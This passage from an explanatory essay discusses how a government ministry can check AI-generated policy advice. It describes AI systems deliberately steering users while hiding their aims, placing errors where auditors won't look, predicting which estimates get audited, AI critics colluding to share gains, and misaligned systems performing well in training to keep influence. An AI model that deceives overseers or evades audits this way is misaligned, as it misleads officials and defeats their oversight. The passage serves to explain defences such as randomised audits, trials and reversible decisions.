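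Disagreement between models is more useful than agreement. If two models give incompatible answers, at least one must be wrong, so an official knows which answers to investigate. As with human reviewers, the ministry can make agreement more informative by giving the models different evidence, such as bank records for one and household surveys for another.

### Honest mistakes and deliberate steering

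The flaws described so far could all be unintentional. A system could also steer users towards a different result from the one they asked for. A company could cause this on purpose, for example by instructing its model to recommend plans that need more of the company's services. Yudkowsky is more concerned that an AI could acquire its own aims and choose its answers to hide them.

Steering is harder to detect than honest mistakes because the system can put errors where people don't look. If 15 of the plan's 300 estimates are honest mistakes, an auditor who checks 30 at random has about an 80% chance of finding at least one. If a system can steer the plan by changing only one estimate, the chance of finding it is 10%. If the system can also predict which 30 the auditor will check, it can change a different one, and the chance falls to zero. Auditors should check every estimate that could reverse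 the recommendation, and choose the others to check at random after the plan arrives.

| Check | Honest mistakes | Steering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading the cited sources | Reveals invented and misread sources | Reveals false citations, but not a biased selection of true ones |
| Scoring earlier forecasts | Reveals bias and overconfidence | Reveals little if only the most important advice is false |
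| Looking for contradictions | Reveals some errors of reasoning | Fails if the false story is consistent |
| A randomised trial | Reveals a wrong effect estimate | Also works, unless the harm comes later or affects something the trial doesn't measure |
| Expert review | Reveals flaws that the experts know to look for | Misses flaws outside their knowledge |
| An AI critic or debate | Works best if the critic is better than the judge at finding flaws | Also works, unless the critic has the same aim or can't locate the flaw |
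| Asking several models | Reveals mistakes they don't share | Can reveal steering by one model, if the others don't share its aim |

A trial is the strongest of these checks because it works regardless of why the advice is wrong. If grants fail to raise incomes in the chosen villages, the ministry learns this whether the adviser made a mistake or was deliberately steering the ministry.

The weakest assumption behind AI critics is that they will work against the system they criticise. Yudkowsky thinks that sufficiently advanced systems could cooperate instead, for instance by agreeing to share the gains from a plan that one of them was supposed to check. The cooperation he describes requires systems to reason reliably about each other's code, which he says human-level systems could not do. Christiano replies that developers can train critics by selecting those that raise compelling objections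 to other systems' proposals, without relying on the critics' incentives. This works only to the extent that the people or models selecting the critics can tell compelling objections from bad ones.

### Does a good record justify a big decision?

Suppose a system has made 1,000 accurate forecasts for the ministry, mostly about next month's food prices and how many payments would arrive on time. It now recommends leasing a third of the country's farmland to foreign companies for 99 years. The record is good evidence that the system can forecast food prices, but much weaker evidence that the lease is a good idea, because the lease is unlike anything the ministry has scored.

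Christiano expects early powerful systems to carry out large projects by combining skills they learned on smaller tasks, where feedback comes faster. If so, a system's record on small tasks is relevant to how it will do on large ones. But a system can correctly predict each farm's harvest and still be wrong about how food prices, wages and politics will change when thousands of families lose their land at once.

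The record is even less useful for detecting steering. If an honest system and a steering one would each get 95% of the small forecasts right, the record can't help the ministry tell them apart, so a 5% chance of steering before the 1,000 forecasts is still 5% afterwards. Christiano and Yudkowsky largely agree on this. Christiano accepts that at some level of capability, systems with very different motives would all perform well in training, because doing so would help them keep their influence.

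How much a 5% risk matters depends on whether the ministry can undo the decision. Suppose the lease would gain the country $1 billion if the advice is good and lose it $50 billion if it is bad. With a 95% chance that the advice is good, the expected result is a loss of about $1.6 billion:

0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.55

If the ministry instead offers five-year leases on a few estates, the gain might fall to $0.1 billion and the possible loss to $0.5 billion. With the same adviser and record, the expected result is then a gain of $70 million. The ministry would also learn how the companies treat their workers before it leased more land. If the system claims that only a 99-year lease on all the land would work, the ministry should ask for evidence of that too.

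Refusing advice can also do permanent harm. A child who goes hungry while officials wait for better evidence may never fully recover. If a famine has begun and a system with a good record recommends buying grain, the ministry should buy it even though it can't check every detail of the advice. Buying too much would waste money, but the ministry could sell some of it later.
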